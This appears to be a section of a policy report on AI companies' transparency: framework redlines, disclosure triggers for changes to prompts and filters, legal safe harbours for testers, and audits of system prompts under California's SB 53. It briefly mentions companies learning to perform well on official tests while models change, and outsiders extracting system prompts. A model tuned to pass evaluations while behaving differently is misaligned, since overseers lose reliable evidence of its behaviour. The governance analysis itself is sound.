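This last provision is the proposal's weak point, because a redline shows every edit but not which ones matter or whether they strengthen or weaken the policy. Zhu acknowledges that companies could comply in form only, by publishing redlines without flagging the important changes. A company could hide one deleted promise among hundreds of harmless edits. Requiring both a redline and a list would help, since readers could check the redline for anything missing from the list.

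Companies could reasonably object that a list of weakened commitments would help anyone suing them. The Raine complaint shows that this risk is real, but also that lawyers can find the changes themselves when old versions survive. Companies could also worry that a list would make a sensible simplification look like a retreat, but they could explain their reasons beside each entry.

The duty would also help auditors, because an auditor who checks a company against its current framework accepts every earlier weakening as the starting point. The AI Office may be able to avoid this without a new law, because it receives successive versions of a framework and could compare them.

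### Disclosure triggers and protection for testers

A list of framework changes would not explain why the security engineer got a refusal in August and help in October, because the cause could be a filter or a system prompt. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that would cover the rest of the system.

| Trigger | Example | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Component | It edits a system prompt, filter or routing rule | Record the change in a log within a fixed period |
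| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a threshold | Update its documentation |
| Capability | Refusals change significantly on a safety test, or a dangerous new ability appears | Evaluate the model again in full |

The component trigger would help the engineer most. If the log showed a change to the cybersecurity filter in September, the engineer would have a likely explanation and a date. It would also be the easiest rule to apply, since a company knows when it edits a filter but has to run tests to detect drift. However, a company that edits its prompts every week would fill the log with trivial entries, and readers couldn't tell from an entry such as "updated classifier" whether the filter had become stricter. More detail would help the public, but it could also help people get around the filter.

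Someone has to choose the tests and set the thresholds for drift and capability, which Abraham and Bucknall leave open. They also warn that companies may learn to perform well on the official tests while their models change in other ways. Changing the tests regularly, or giving trusted outsiders secret ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it. The proposal fits hosted models best, because a company can't log what others do to weights they have downloaded.

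Companies would probably resist because the triggers would cost money, expose them to more audits and make quick changes harder. Abraham and Bucknall reply that aviation, medicine and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes, though they don't claim that AI carries the same risks. The comparison shows that such rules can coexist with technical progress, but not that the benefits would justify these burdens in AI.

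Outsiders also need permission to check what companies disclose. The terms of six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied may restrict benchmarking, but only Cohere's mention it explicitly, banning use of the service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict customers from using their services to build competing products. An academic who counts a model's refusals is probably not building a competitor, so these five companies' terms may create a legal risk but don't clearly ban such research.

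In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and news reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set period. The ban on commercial purposes could exclude newspapers and audit firms, which are usually businesses but are among those best placed to use the protection. If testers had to notify the company in advance, the company could give their accounts special treatment. Notifying it after the test would avoid this.

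### Publishing prompts or auditing them in private

Companies have real reasons to keep system prompts from attackers and competitors. But outsiders extract many prompts anyway, so secrecy may hide the text from ordinary users more than from determined attackers. The argument for secrecy is stronger for instructions that a filter adds only in risky conversations, since those are harder to extract.

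For *Who Controls the Conversation*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 users of AI systems. Eighty-nine per cent wanted some transparency about system prompts, including 21 per cent who said it depended on the situation. But 73 per cent said security risks were a valid argument against publishing the prompts, and 57 per cent said the same of the risk of misuse.

These answers are compatible because transparency doesn't require publishing everything. When Neumann and colleagues asked what companies should disclose, the full prompt was the most popular option but got only 27 per cent of the choices, while a summary got 23 per cent. About 55 per cent of those who answered a question on timing wanted information when the system was updated. A notice such as "We changed how Claude handles hacking questions" might therefore satisfy many users better than a 3,000-word prompt.

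The survey is small, and 44 per cent of the participants used AI at least daily, so it may not represent the wider public. Participants also answered separate questions about wanting transparency and accepting the risks, so the results can't show how many people would still want a prompt published if that made the product easier to attack.

Lin and colleagues prefer confidential audits. Before release, companies would submit their prompts to independent auditors, who would check for problems such as manipulation or missing safety rules. Companies could receive a public certificate for prompts that passed and would get a report on what to fix in the others. The audits would keep the text confidential while covering prompts that no company currently publishes.

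The main difficulty is that a company can edit a prompt minutes after an audit. Neumann and colleagues show that xAI added and deleted instructions for Grok several times within a week in July 2025. A certificate would quickly become meaningless unless it applied to one exact version, which the auditor could identify by a hash of the approved prompt. Outsiders would still have to trust the company to report honestly which prompt it was running.

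With an audit, the public also has to trust the auditor, who may depend on the company for future work. Anyone can find a mistake in published rules, including people with expertise the auditor lacks. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the general rules, as Anthropic does for its apps, and have auditors check the parts that would help attackers if published.

### Whether scrutiny makes companies publish less

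Companies could respond to scrutiny by publishing less or by making vaguer promises. The most likely example of the first is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, whose first three versions are no longer on the portal that hosts it.

The changelog that Zhu reproduces shows that Anthropic twice revised a threshold for AI systems that automate AI research, first in version 1.2, dated 8 June 2026, and again in version 2, dated 24 July. Anthropic also revised a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in version 1.2. Without the earlier texts, outsiders can't tell whether the automation threshold became easier or harder to reach.

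This is a real loss for accountability, but it's weak evidence that Anthropic hid anything because of scrutiny. The portal may replace old files with new ones. A company trying to avoid attention would have little reason to publish a changelog describing the versions it removed. Anthropic keeps old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy available and has published redlines for most of its recent revisions, so it has not generally stopped showing its changes. It could settle much of the question by restoring the three files.

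The disclosure figures don't show a clear effect of the law either. Zhu found that companies failed to fully announce 60 per cent of material changes in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent in those completed afterwards. But only Anthropic and Google DeepMind completed revisions in both periods. The share of changes not fully announced rose from 56 to 67 per cent for Anthropic and fell from 75 to 48 per cent for Google DeepMind.

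The greater risk is probably that companies will make their promises vaguer. SB 53 requires companies to keep the promises in their frameworks but lets them decide what to promise. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, and OpenAI's defence in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute relied partly on its framework being ambiguous. OpenAI wrote that framework before the law took effect, so the dispute doesn't show that it made the passage vague on purpose. To test whether the law makes frameworks vaguer, a researcher could count how often companies replace numbers or firm verbs with looser wording before and after the law, and compare them with companies that the law doesn't cover.

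Scrutiny sometimes has the opposite effect. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the "white genocide" incident, for example, although it did so incompletely.

### What access to internal evidence adds

A grade based mostly on public documents, such as the Future of Life Institute's, depends partly on what a company chooses to publish. For example, a company's description of how it monitors its models might look equally good whether or not the monitoring worked well. An auditor or regulator with access to internal records could check how well it worked.

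A company may be able to choose which records a reviewer with privileged access sees, and the public can't examine confidential records for itself.

Public version histories can make such reviews more useful by helping reviewers decide what to ask for. Anthropic's May 2025 redline, for example, would prompt a reviewer to ask whether the company's security had met the old insider standard.
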